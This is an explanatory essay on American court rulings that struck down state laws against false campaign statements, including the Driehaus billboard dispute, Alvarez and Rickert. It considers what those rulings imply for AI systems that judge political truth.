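# What Struck-Down Election Falsehood Laws Imply for AI Systems That Judge Truth

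## What did the election falsehood laws forbid?

An election falsehood law punishes false statements about candidates or ballot questions in a campaign. Several American states had such laws, and between 1998 and 2016 courts struck down those of Washington, Minnesota, Massachusetts and Ohio on free speech grounds. The laws were meant to keep people from voting on the basis of lies. Each one required someone to decide which political statements were false, and much of the courts' criticism concerned that decision and the people who made it. AI systems can now make millions of such decisions for companies and governments, so the cases are relevant to them too.

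### The billboard in Ohio

In March 2010 the House of Representatives passed the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, by 219 votes to 212, as the Sixth Circuit recounted in *Anthony List v. Driehaus*. Steve Driehaus, an Ohio Democrat who opposed abortion, had denounced the bill because it did not stop federal tax money from paying for abortions, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Ends Driehaus's Defamation Case*. He had said he would not support it unless Congress added a prohibition. Congress did not add one, but he voted for the bill.

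The Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to make an issue of that vote in the autumn election. It planned billboards reading "Shame on Steve Driehaus! Driehaus voted FOR taxpayer-funded abortion." The company that owned the billboard space refused to show the message after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts in *Constitutionality of Proscriptions on False Statements About Candidates* (2023). On October 4, about four weeks before the election, Driehaus also complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, the state agency that policed campaign law. He did not dispute his vote, but argued that the billboard was false because the Act did not specifically appropriate any federal money for abortions. The dispute was over what the Act would pay for and whether "taxpayer-funded abortion" was a fair name for it.

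A panel of the Commission voted 2–1 that there was probable cause to believe the List had broken the law. Driehaus then demanded testimony from three of the List's officials and subpoenaed officials of allied groups. He also asked for the List's communications with political party committees and members of Congress, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). The List sued in federal court on October 18, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of speech from government. Both sides agreed to postpone the Commission's full hearing until after the election. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, and the Commission never ruled on whether the billboard was false.

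Driehaus countersued the List for defamation, the legal claim for damage to reputation. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, ruled against him. It found that the List's statements were not completely devoid of truth and that the List had not made them with actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. A state panel working to an election deadline had earlier seen grounds to suspect a crime in the same accusation, but the federal judges had years to consider it and applied a stricter test.

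### Ohio's ban and the steps behind it

The law that Driehaus invoked is in the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3517.21 Infiltration of campaign* (1995), which lists ten things that nobody may do in campaign materials, knowingly and with intent to affect the result. Most are narrow. A campaign may not say "re-elect" about someone who has never won the office, invent a degree or professional license for a candidate, falsely report a conviction for theft, or make up an endorsement. An official could check most of these claims by looking at a diploma or court docket or by making a phone call. The ninth item bans false statements about a candidate's voting record, which the section defines as recorded yes or no votes. The tenth, a catch-all, bans any false statement about a candidate if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and designed it to help elect or defeat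 that candidate. A parallel section covered ballot issues.

The List challenged only the ninth and tenth items, and the federal courts struck down both. Their rulings did not affect the eight narrow items.

Actual malice concerns what a speaker knew or suspected about a statement's truth, not whether the speaker felt spite. A campaigner who hates a candidate but gets a fact wrong in good faith has not acted with actual malice. Ohio's catch-all therefore applied only if a statement was false and the speaker knew or suspected so when making it. Checking the statement against the record can establish only whether it was false.

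In a brief to the Supreme Court, the Ohio Attorney General (2014) pointed out that the ban applied to any "person", so it covered a blogger, a Facebook comment and a homemade sign as well as a television advertisement. Anyone who distributed a false statement could also face a complaint, so a billboard company had reason to worry about somebody else's slogan.

Enforcement began with a complaint, which anyone could file, including the rival candidate. If the complaint arrived within 60 days of a primary or 90 days of a general election, a panel of at least three commissioners had to hold a hearing, normally within three days. The panel decided only whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think someone had broken the law. The Commission's rules let the panel decide without taking evidence or having the accused speaker present. The panel could dismiss the complaint, send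 it to the full Commission or order an investigation. The hearing and its outcome were public.

The full Commission then heard the case and could find a violation only on clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not". If it found one, it could refer the case to a county prosecutor or, under its own regulations, issue a reprimand. Only a criminal court could impose the serious penalties, which for a first offense were up to six months in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both. Complaints filed outside the pre-election window went straight to the full Commission.

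The commissioners who judged these cases were political appointees by design. The governor appointed six of the seven, three from each major party, on the recommendation of the parties' caucuses in the legislature, and those six chose a seventh with no party affiliation. State law did not require any of them to have legal training. The even split might be defended as balance because neither party could outvote the other without the independent member, but a panel of three could decide a case by one vote, as it did with the billboard.

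### Minnesota's version

Minnesota had judges decide these cases instead. The state had punished defamatory campaign speech about candidates since 1893, according to the Eighth Circuit in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2011), but it added ballot questions only in 1988. That addition, which was later challenged in court, made it a crime to take part in preparing or spreading paid political advertising or campaign material that was false about the effect of a ballot question, if the person knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The law exempted news items and editorial comment in the media.

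At first, the law could be enforced only through prosecution, which was mandatory. In 2004 the legislature added a civil stage before prosecution, modeled on Ohio's procedure. Beam (2014), in a second appeals ruling titled *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, describes the steps. Anyone could complain to the state's Office of Administrative Hearings within a year of the statement. The office immediately assigned an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes for the executive branch. The judge decided whether the complaint described a violation on its face and whether there was probable cause, moving faster if an election was near. If the complaint survived, three such judges held a hearing with evidence. They could impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000, which Ohio's commissioners could not do for a false statement, and could also refer the case to the county attorney for prosecution.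 The accused could appeal to a court.

In 2006, for example, a committee supporting a school-funding measure filed a complaint about the campaign materials of a group that opposed the measure. A judge found that the complaint made out a case and scheduled a hearing. A panel dismissed the complaint several months later, after the group and its chairman had spent more than $1,900 on lawyers.

Minnesota's law was worded much like Ohio's, but judges applied it rather than party nominees, so it was less open to charges of partisanship. The federal appeals court still struck down its ballot-question provision, nine days before a trial judge struck down Ohio's ban. So replacing politicians with trained, neutral adjudicators was not enough to fix what was wrong with these laws.

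### Why the laws once looked safe

For two decades Ohio had good reason to think that its law was constitutional. In *Pestrak v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1991), the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban on its face and, for the most part, in the way the state enforced it. Since 1964 the Supreme Court had allowed public officials to win defamation suits over false statements made with actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The Sixth Circuit concluded that the Constitution does not protect such falsehoods, even in politics. On that view, Ohio's ban covered only unprotected speech, so courts did not need to ask whether the state's way of stopping it was too restrictive or poorly designed.

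*Pestrak* upheld the ban with limits. The court struck down some other provisions, required clear and convincing evidence before the state could punish a speaker, and stressed the need for prompt review by a judge. The procedure it reviewed was also milder, because under the 1986 version of the law the Commission issued no probable-cause findings and ruled only after it had finished investigating. The legislature added the early public finding in 1995, the same year the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban again in *Briggs*.

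Ohio's catch-all was weak, in hindsight, because it did not require harm. Defamation law requires both falsity and injury to someone's reputation, but the catch-all covered flattering and trivial lies as well as vicious ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that falsity alone strips speech of protection, in *United States v. Alvarez*, a case about false claims to military medals. A federal trial judge in Minnesota still upheld that state's law after *Alvarez*, ruling that it passed the most demanding constitutional test. Ohio's Attorney General kept one team defending the Commission in the Supreme Court, but he also hired outside counsel to file a separate brief telling the justices he had serious concerns about the law.

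Once knowing falsehoods had some protection, courts had to examine these laws like any other restriction on speech. They first asked whether the law was content-based, meaning that it applied to speech because of its subject or message, unlike a limit on loudspeaker volume. Ohio's ban was plainly content-based because it covered only false statements about candidates during campaigns. A content-based law must ordinarily survive strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it actually serves that interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

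In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), Chief Judge Cole of the Sixth Circuit accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that its law was not narrowly tailored to that interest. The law restricted too much speech because it punished trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size, as well as lies about important votes. It also did not guarantee a final ruling before election day, so it might not protect the election. Cole further objected that the state could summon a billboard executive who had merely carried the message.

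In 2025 Ohio's legislature abolished the Elections Commission, effective January 1, 2026, and created a five-member Election Integrity Commission under the secretary of state, but it left the ban on false campaign statements in the code, including both items the courts had struck down. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 96 Final Analysis* says it is unclear whether the new bodies might resume enforcing the ban, and suggests that a court might then ask whether the new procedure fixes the old defects. Some of those defects were in the wording, which the legislature did not change. When voters complained in October 2026 about a campaign ad in which a candidate's estranged mother called the candidate a liar, the state reviewed whether the ad had the right disclaimer and a lawful source of funds, according to Raw Story's *GOP official's office flooded with complaints after Vivek Ramaswamy's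 MAGA abuser ad* (2026).

### Putting an AI system in the commissioners' place

An AI adjudicator is an AI system whose verdict on whether a statement is true has consequences for the statement or its speaker. A chatbot that tells a user that a campaign slogan is misleading has only offered an opinion. If the same model's answer gets a post removed or shown to fewer people, suspends an account, or starts a legal case, the model is doing a version of what Ohio's panel did in October 2010. No court in the Ohio or Minnesota cases considered software, so anything those rulings imply about AI adjudicators is inference, and that inference depends on who runs the system.

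Suppose the List had posted its slogan on a social network, and the company had removed it under its own rules because its model rated the slogan false. The First Amendment generally restrains only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government, and no statute or official would have been involved. The rulings against Ohio and Minnesota therefore would not bind the company, but they might still be a useful guide to the mistakes it would be likely to make.

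Now suppose a legislature orders social networks to remove false statements about candidates before an election and fines those that fail, and the company runs the same model to comply. A private firm's software still judges what is false, but the state imposes the penalty. The company's position is close to that of the billboard company in 2010, which had no stake in the abortion argument and a strong reason to avoid legal trouble.

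Finally, a government agency might use the model itself. An elections commission might have it screen incoming complaints, or let it make the probable-cause finding in place of three commissioners. The rulings apply most directly to this use, because the statute, the public finding and the threat of prosecution would stay the same, and the only change would be that a model judges whether a statement is false.

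## Why did courts refuse to let officials decide political truth?

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez attended his first meeting as a board member of a California water district, where he introduced himself as a retired marine and falsely claimed to have received the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had also lied about playing hockey for the Detroit Red Wings and marrying a Mexican starlet, but only the lie about the medal was a crime. The federal Stolen Valor Act of 2005 punished false claims to a military decoration with up to six months in prison, or up to a year if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal, and in 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Act in *United States v. Alvarez*.

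Everyone in the case agreed that Alvarez had made a false statement, so the justices had to decide whether government may punish a statement simply because it is false. The case did not involve a campaign advertisement, but election falsehood laws depended on the answer.

### Nine justices and one lie

Justice Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four justices, the largest group on the winning side but one vote short of a majority. The government had argued that false statements have no value in themselves and deserve protection only where punishing them would deter people from saying true things. Kennedy replied that the law had long allowed punishment for a few traditional kinds of speech, such as fraud, defamation and incitement, but had never treated falsity alone as enough. Fraud and defamation harm someone's finances or reputation, while the Stolen Valor Act covered a lie told to anyone,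 anywhere, for any reason. If Congress could make that a crime, Kennedy saw nothing to stop it or the states from making an endless list of subjects on which lying was illegal. He wrote that the country's tradition was against having "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", the office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites the record to suit the ruling party.

Kennedy also rejected the reasoning of *Pestrak*, which had treated the actual malice rule as proof that knowing lies have no protection. He pointed out that the rule exists to allow more speech by protecting people who make honest mistakes, and he refused to use it to justify new bans.

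The plurality then applied "the most exacting scrutiny", meaning strict scrutiny. It accepted that the government had a strong interest in protecting the honor of its medals, but found no proof that the Act was necessary to do so. Counterspeech, or speech that answers a false statement, had already countered Alvarez's lie. People thought he was a phony before the FBI began investigating, critics ridiculed him online, newspapers reported the lie, and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

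Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, supplied the fifth and sixth votes on a different ground. They used intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that asks whether a law harms speech out of proportion to the good it does, given the alternatives. Breyer thought the Act had a substantial purpose and that lies about easily checked facts add little to public debate, but he objected to the Act's breadth and the power this gave prosecutors. Because false statements are so common, a government that can prosecute any of them can choose whom to pursue. His example was a government that charges a pacifist who falsely claims to be a war hero but ignores similar lies by members of other political groups. He thought Congress could write a narrower law, perhaps one that required proof of harm, as most laws against lying already do.

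Justice Alito dissented, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas. They would have upheld the Act because it punished only knowing lies about facts that were within the speaker's own knowledge and that an investigator could almost always prove or disprove. They thought such lies had no value and that banning them would not deter truthful speech, a point Alvarez's lawyer had conceded at oral argument.

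Yet in the same dissent, Alito warned that if the state punished supposedly false speech on matters of public concern, such as history, religion or the arts, there would be "a grave and unacceptable danger" that it would also silence the truth. He accepted that statements on such subjects can be true or false, and that people can often find out which, but he thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth." Breyer quoted this warning with approval. The justices disagreed about whether the state could safely punish lies about medals, but none of them defended a general power to punish falsehood in public debate.

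### From the medal to the campaign

Washington State's Supreme Court had faced the question 14 years earlier, in a case from an actual campaign. In 1991 the state's voters rejected Initiative 119, which would have authorized physician-assisted suicide. Its opponents had distributed a leaflet that said "Your eye doctor could kill you," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *State law barring falsehoods in campaign ads struck down*. After the initiative's supporters complained, the state sued the opposing committee under a law against sponsoring, with actual malice, a political advertisement that contained a false statement of material fact. The state sought fines of up to $10,000. The trial judge found nothing materially false in the leaflet and dismissed the suit but upheld the law. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had joined the case, asked the state's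 highest court to strike the law down.

The court struck down the law by five votes to four. Sanders (1998), in *State v. 119 Vote No! Committee*, wrote that the state was assuming it had "an independent right to determine truth and falsity" when citizens argue about politics, and denied that any such right exists. Only two colleagues signed that opinion. Justice Madsen, joined by Justice Alexander, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it covered ballot measures, which have no reputation to injure. She thought a narrower law against deliberate lies about candidates might stand. The other four justices would have upheld the law, although they agreed that the leaflet had not violated it.

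The legislature followed Madsen's suggestion and in 1999 rewrote the law to cover only false statements about candidates. Three years later Marilou Rickert, a Green Party candidate for the state senate, mailed voters a brochure saying that the incumbent, Tim Sheldon, had "voted to close a facility for the developmentally challenged in his district." Sheldon filed a complaint after winning with about 79 percent of the vote, according to the ACLU of Washington, which represented Rickert. After a hearing in July 2003, the Public Disclosure Commission, the state's campaign regulator, found that Sheldon had not voted to close the facility, that it was not a facility for the developmentally challenged, and that Rickert had acted with actual malice. It fined her $1,000.

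In 2007 the state's highest court struck down the rewritten law too, again by five votes to four. Johnson (2007), in *Rickert v. State, Public Disclosure Com'n*, wrote for four justices that a government which acts as "the final arbiter of truth in political debate" is at odds with the First Amendment. Alexander, by then chief justice, cast the fifth vote but thought the lead opinion went too far. He wrote that government may punish defamatory political speech, and that this law failed only because it also covered false statements that were not defamatory. Madsen, whose earlier opinion had prompted the new law, dissented and called the decision "an invitation to lie with impunity." Judging by its title, Truthdig's *Politicians Free to Lie In Washington State* took up the same theme.

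The broad claim that the state may not judge political truth at all therefore won three of nine votes on the Washington Supreme Court in 1998 and four in 2007. A majority in *Rickert* supported only the narrower ruling that a law against false campaign statements must not reach beyond defamation.

Prosecutors defending Minnesota's ban on false statements about ballot questions argued before the Eighth Circuit that the milder test from Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez* applied. No opinion in that case had five votes, and lower courts then usually follow the narrowest ground that supports the result, which the prosecutors said was Breyer's. Judge Beam, writing for a three-judge panel in 2014, rejected this argument. He reasoned that *Alvarez* concerned a lie about a medal, and that Breyer had tied his milder test to easily verified facts outside politics. Speech about a ballot question is political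 speech, so it gets strict scrutiny regardless of *Alvarez*. Beam wrote that "[t]he citizenry, not the government, should be the monitor of falseness".

Courts are sharply split over whether government may punish lies in election campaigns, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected*, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

All these opinions combine three arguments against letting officials judge campaign speech: officials make mistakes, they have a stake in the outcome, and judging political truth belongs to voters even if officials are accurate and fair. The courts didn't need to separate these arguments because all three apply to a human commission, but they might not all apply to an AI adjudicator.

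### Officials make mistakes

Several judges explained why political claims are hard to judge. Johnson thought it naive to assume that government could reliably tell fact from opinion in political speech, which usually contains much of both. Beam noted that in ballot campaigns the supposed falsehood is often a prediction about what will happen if the measure passes. The ACLU and the leaflet's sponsors had similarly argued in Washington that nobody can know whether a statement about a proposed law's effects is true until the law takes effect. Alito added that a scholarly consensus can turn out to be wrong.

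A Nevada case illustrates the kind of ruling these judges feared. In the late 1990s the state gave its ethics commission power to fine candidates up to $30,000 for untruthful advertising. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Truth and campaign speech*, the commission fined Bob Beers, a candidate for the state assembly, $5,000 in 1998 for an advertisement about a primary opponent that was truthful but, in the commission's view, misleading. Beers never paid, and a federal judge rejected the law in 2005. This account comes from an editorial that opposed such laws, but the error it describes is easy to make. A commission that can punish misleading impressions as well as false statements has to decide what readers will infer, which it can seldom check against a record.

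Officials did not always get it wrong. In one Minnesota case, supporters of a school construction bond complained about seventeen statements in their opponents' material. A judge dismissed fourteen of the complaints at the start and a panel dismissed the other three after a hearing, finding that the statements were true, were opinion, or did not concern the measure's effect. Every result was defensible, but the Eighth Circuit still treated the case as evidence against the law because the speakers had to go through the complaint process over protected speech.

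In the leading cases, the courts struck down the laws even though officials had the facts right. Kennedy wrote that there was no room to argue about shades of meaning in what Alvarez had said. Johnson accepted that Rickert had made "knowingly false or reckless statements" about Sheldon, but he still struck down the law. The courts were judging the laws as a whole, so they could consider the risk of error in other cases. Still, judges who thought the commission had been correct about Rickert were plainly worried about something else as well.

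A better judge could answer this argument. One post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy treats the constitutional question as a comparison of which institution is most effective at finding the truth about a given kind of statement. On that view, if an AI system judged claims about voting records more accurately than a panel of commissioners, the case against letting government act on the system's findings would be weaker for those claims.

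But better accuracy helps only where a claim has a factual answer. A model with full access to the Affordable Care Act and the federal budget could report every dollar that might reach an abortion provider and still not settle whether Driehaus had voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion", because the dispute was partly about what the phrase means. Alito raised a further difficulty in his dissent. If government may ban some false statements about history, "how certain must it be that a statement is false", and who should make that calculation? A model can attach a probability to its verdict, which a commissioner rarely does. However accurate the model is, somebody must still make the political choice of the probability at which punishment begins, which also determines how many true statements the system will punish along with the false ones.

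### Officials have a stake in the outcome

The judges' second worry was that officials would use the power to help themselves. The oldest American example is the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false writings against the government. In practice, the Act let the government decide which criticisms of itself were false. Sanders compared Washington State's law to it directly.

One problem in *Rickert* was that Washington's governor appointed the members of the Public Disclosure Commission, so a governor running for re-election could have appointees judging what opponents said during the race. Johnson also found bias in how the law was drafted. It exempted what candidates said about themselves, so a candidate could lie about his own record but not about his rival's. The state defended the law as a protection for honest elections, but Johnson suspected that legislators had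 been protecting candidates, including themselves. Madsen replied in dissent that lawmakers may deal with the worst part of a problem first.

Madsen also had an answer on the commissioners. Since 1984 the Supreme Court had required judges in cases of this kind to examine the whole record for themselves instead of deferring to whoever ruled first, so independent judges would make the final decision even if appointees decided first. That is a good answer if the judges rule in time. Rickert's fine stood until the court of appeals reversed it in 2005, three years after the election. Breyer warned, with campaigns in mind, that a prosecution could radically change an election result, and a later acquittal would not reverse that result.

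An AI adjudicator escapes only part of this objection. It has no seat to defend and owes no governor a favor. A commissioner who wants to punish an opponent can do so quietly in a close case, but outsiders can test the same model, with the same instructions, on matched statements from both parties. Still, someone with a stake in the verdicts can choose the model, write its instructions, decide which sources it treats as reliable, and replace it if they dislike its verdicts. Johnson's complaint about the exemption for self-praise was about the people who wrote the rule, so it would be just as strong if a machine applied the rule perfectly.

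Unbiased rulings also would not prevent the unfairness in Breyer's pacifist example, which lies in the choice of whom to prosecute. The judge who convicts the pacifist makes no error, because the pacifist did lie. A model that ruled without bias on every complaint would still produce lopsided results if an agency sent it mostly one side's advertisements, or if one party filed more complaints. Checking everything would remove that selection, and software might make this affordable where human panels could not. But it would also bring the state much closer to what alarmed Kennedy about the Stolen Valor Act, a prohibition that applied in every setting.

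A private company that runs such a system may also have interests in who wins an election, although these rulings do not bind it.

### The judgment belongs to voters

The third argument applies even if the judge is always right and always fair. Justice Jackson gave its classic statement in 1945, and both of Washington's lead opinions quote it: "every person must be his own watchman for truth," because the founders did not trust any government to do the job. Sanders argued that a state that shields voters from falsehood assumes they are too ignorant or uninterested to find out for themselves, which he called "patronizing and paternalistic." On this view, citizens govern themselves through political speech, so an official who removes a claim from the debate makes part of their decision for them.

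The strongest objection to these rulings is that government routinely judges the truth of statements, and people generally accept it. Justice Talmadge, who voted to uphold Washington's law in 1998, pointed to perjury, which had been a crime there since territorial days. He accused the lead opinion of assuming that the people had no authority to require anyone to tell the truth. Defamation is harder to reconcile with the rulings because it covers political speech. A jury may decide that a campaign lied about a candidate and order it to pay damages, and it is not obvious why this is allowed if only voters may judge political truth.

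Sanders answered with a distinction he took from the law professor Charles Fried. A defamation suit vindicates a private right, since an identifiable person seeks compensation for a damaged reputation. Washington's law let the government sue on behalf of the public, to protect voters from being persuaded by false statements. The distinction holds up fairly well, because it explains why Driehaus could bring a defamation case against the Susan B. Anthony List, which he lost on the merits, even though the state could not prosecute the group over the same billboard for misleading voters. It also narrows the argument considerably, to the claim that officials may not find political statements false for the purpose of protecting voters from believing them.

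A second objection is that lies take the decision away from voters, who should be the ones to make it. The Supreme Court said in 1964 that using a known lie as a political tool is at odds with the premises of democratic government. Madsen's dissent in *Rickert* drew on this and on work by the law professor William Marshall, who argued in 2004 that false campaign speech misinforms voters, shifts debate toward answering attacks, increases distrust, and deters good candidates from running. A voter who chooses based on a false report of a candidate's criminal conviction has not governed himself in any useful sense. The objection is right about the harm, but the case for a ban is weaker, because a ban protects voters' judgment by letting an official judge the claim first.

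The opinions are weakest where they explain why voters should have the last word. Sanders and Beam both say that citizens can sort true claims from false ones by themselves, which is a prediction about voters' accuracy. If that is the reason, evidence could defeat it, and a model that detected falsehoods far better than the average voter would be a strong argument for letting the model decide. Another possible reason is that the decision belongs to voters, as the vote itself does, even when they decide badly. Evidence about accuracy has no bearing on that reason. The result in *Rickert* fits this second reason better, because four justices thought the commission had the facts right and still denied it the power to act on them. Those four would also have refused that power to an AI system in the commission's place.

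### When there is no time to answer

Courts rely on counterspeech, rather than punishment by officials, to deal with political lies. The doctrine goes back to Justice Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, "not enforced silence". The full passage, quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, opens with the condition "if there be time", which later judges tend to pass over.

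In a campaign, there may not be time to rebut a falsehood before the vote. Washington defended its law as a guard against last-minute falsehoods that the other side could not rebut, and Minnesota's prosecutors made a similar argument about messages targeted at voters in the final days. The trial judge in Minnesota added that a rich campaign can drown out a poor one's correction. Scholarly opinion partly supports these arguments. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy comparing truth-finding institutions grants that election lies are especially dangerous because they often come when "there is little time to respond", though it also notes that an opponent is unlikely to miss them. Another post on the site observes that misinformation spreads much faster than anyone can remove or counter it.

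Alito instead questioned whether anyone would check at all. More than 600 Virginia residents had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor in a single year. Of 49 people recorded as recipients in a Library of Congress oral history project, 24 had never received it. The plurality and Breyer suggested a public register of awards, but the Defense Department had said it could list only certain top honors awarded since 2001. A candidate's lies get more scrutiny than a stranger's war stories because an opponent has a strong reason to check them.

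Judges therefore disagree about what follows when a fact is easy to check. Alito thought it was safe to punish lies about such facts because officials would rarely get them wrong, while Breyer and Sanders thought it was unnecessary because anyone could look up the register or read the initiative. An AI system that was reliable only on these facts would be most trustworthy where the courts saw the least need for an official ruling. The case for using it would have to rest on lies that people could refute easily but not in time.

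Beam replied that the law did not solve the problem of time either. If counterspeech comes too late in the last week of a campaign, so does a ruling from a panel of judges, and a well-timed false accusation of lying can do its own damage. Sanders made the same point about a bogus complaint on the eve of an election. He also cited a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court refused to uphold a ban on anonymous leaflets that was defended as a way to prevent last-minute smears. That ban failed because it covered a great deal of speech unrelated to smears, so the decision is a weak guide to how the Court would treat a law confined to the final days.

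Beam's reply depends on official procedure being slow, but a model can rule in seconds. That speed would remove one of the Eighth Circuit's reasons for preferring counterspeech, at least for statements a model can judge well. But a wrong ruling could then come the night before the vote, leaving the speaker no more time to answer it than the victim of a lie would have had.

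## How did the laws chill speech when few speakers were punished?

The Ohio Elections Commission sent cases to prosecutors only sporadically, according to the Ohio Attorney General, and it often reported that the only penalty was the finding of a violation. In Minnesota, the prosecutors who defended the state's law told the Eighth Circuit that it had led to no criminal prosecutions since 2004. Courts still concluded that both laws chilled speech, meaning that people withheld lawful speech for fear of a penalty, an expense or a mistaken ruling. On the courts' account, a complaint harmed the accused speaker long before any verdict, because the speaker had to answer it in public during the last weeks of a campaign.

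### What happened to 510 complaints

Ohio's records give the best picture of how such a law worked in practice. In the opinion that struck down Minnesota's law, Beam quoted the Attorney General's count of Ohio complaints about candidates from 2001 to 2010:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commission found a violation | 90 | 18% |
| Commission dismissed the complaint after a hearing | 48 | 9% |
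| Complainant withdrew or abandoned it | 112 | 22% |
| Panel found no probable cause | 260 | 51% |
| Total | 510 | 100% |

That is about one complaint a week, and 82 percent of them ended without a finding against the speaker. Some of those speakers may still have made false statements. The Commission needed clear and convincing evidence of a knowing or reckless falsehood, so it had to dismiss complaints about false statements made in good faith, and it never ruled on complaints that people withdrew. The count also covers all ten items in Ohio's list, including the narrow ones about invented degrees and criminal records that the courts left in place.

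A high dismissal rate does not prove abuse. The 260 early dismissals suggest that the panels recognized weak complaints, and the full Commission found a violation in about two-thirds of the cases it heard to the end (90 of 138). Beam wrote that he was not assuming the same thing happened in Minnesota, and he used the Ohio figures to show how such a law could go wrong.

The Attorney General wrote that complainants had typically dropped the 112 abandoned complaints after the election, which suggested to him that many had wanted only a damaging finding before it. A more innocent explanation is that a candidate who has won or lost has little reason to keep paying lawyers. He also reported that 16 of the 21 complaints about ballot issues in 2010 and 2011 seem to have reached a panel within a week of the election. Campaign advertising peaks in that week, so honest complaints would cluster there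 too. Whatever the complainants' motives, the speakers had to defend themselves when they had the least time to spare.

Courts later overturned some of the Commission's findings. In one case, a panel found probable cause against a union in the two weeks before the election, and the full Commission found a violation, four to three, the day before the election. An Ohio appeals court reversed that finding a year and a half later because the statement was ambiguous and the union's reading was rational. In another case, the appeals court ruled two years and eleven months after the election. The Attorney General wrote that few speakers appealed, because a late victory brought them little except more legal bills. The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of how often the Commission was wrong.

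### Suing before anyone is punished

To challenge Ohio's law in federal court, the Susan B. Anthony List had to show standing, meaning that it had suffered an injury or would soon face one. The List insisted that its claim about Driehaus was true, so the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a law against knowing falsehoods posed little threat to it and upheld the dismissal of its suit.

In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Sixth Circuit's ruling. Justice Thomas wrote that the Sixth Circuit had missed the point, because the Commission's panel had found probable cause the first time even though the List believed its claim was accurate. Anyone could file a complaint, including political opponents, and the Commission handled an estimated 20 to 80 complaints about false statements a year. The billboard company had refused the List's message after receiving a lawyer's letter. The Court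 also let the Coalition Opposed to Additional Spending and Taxes sue. The group had planned to make a similar accusation in a mass email but held it back to avoid a complaint.

In this ruling, Thomas counted the burden of Commission proceedings as a harm, but he said the Court did not need to decide whether that burden alone would be injury enough to sue, because a possible criminal prosecution stood behind it. Marty Lederman noticed this caution at the time in SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5*, pointing out that the Commission could not impose sanctions itself. People sometimes read the ruling as saying that the threat of a complaint is enough. Beam also read it broadly less than three months later, writing that the filing of a complaint was "the real injury". If a state agency used an AI model to label campaign statements false, with no fine or prosecution to follow,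 a speaker who sued would raise the question that Thomas left open.

The 2014 ruling did not decide whether Ohio's law was constitutional. The trial judge struck it down that September, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in 2016.

### Five defects in Ohio's law

The Commission defended the law only under intermediate scrutiny and never answered the argument that strict scrutiny applied, which made the case easier for the Sixth Circuit to decide. Cole then found five ways the law was a poor fit for the state's interest in fair elections.

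A complaint filed outside the pre-election window could remain unresolved for six months. A complaint filed inside it got a hearing within days, but the final ruling might still come after the vote, and voters could mistake the early finding of probable cause for an official verdict. The Commission also could not screen out frivolous complaints before that hearing, even those that plainly concerned opinions. A frivolous complainant might have to pay the other side's legal costs, but only after the speaker had gone through the process.

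Two more defects concerned what the law covered. The Commission argued that the law applied only to material falsehoods, meaning ones that mattered, but Cole found no such limit in its text, and neither side could cite a case that had read one into it. The law could therefore punish a lie about a candidate's vote to prolong a congressional debate just as it could a lie about the Affordable Care Act. The other defect was that the law applied to the billboard company as well as the List.

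Cole's last objection was that a probable-cause finding could hurt a campaign that had broken no rule, while an actual liar might escape punishment until after the election. The law also did nothing to repair the harm to the candidate the liar had attacked.

A legislature could fix the defects in coverage by adding the word "material" and exempting companies that only carry other people's messages. The procedural defects are harder to fix because fixing one can make another worse. Cole acknowledged that skipping a screening stage let the panels rule faster. Adding that stage, or giving the accused more time to respond, makes it less likely that the case will end before the vote. Cole did not say whether a law with only some of these defects could be upheld.

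### Why proof of a knowing lie did not help

Minnesota's procedure did have a screening stage, and in the school bond case a judge used it to reject the challenges to fourteen of the seventeen statements. Minnesota's law, like Ohio's, required actual malice, which the prosecutors argued gave honest speakers enough "breathing space". They said the groups suing the state planned to use only exaggeration, conjecture and illogical inferences, none of which the law punished.

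Beam replied that the requirement did not stop anyone from filing a complaint, and that "the real potential damage is done at the time a complaint is filed". A speaker might still worry about being accused over a careless mistake or a true statement that someone else considered false. She might also fear that an opponent would use the law to keep her in litigation whatever she said. A panel would not decide what she had known until the end of the case, when the complainant had to provide clear and convincing evidence. But the accusation could be in the news the day it was filed, and a finding of probable cause would follow on much weaker evidence.

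For the same reason, he gave little weight to the lack of prosecutions. A deputy to Minnesota's attorney general swore that the office had never brought a case under the law and would refuse to bring one against these groups. On that basis, the court dismissed the attorney general from the lawsuit, but it still struck down the law.

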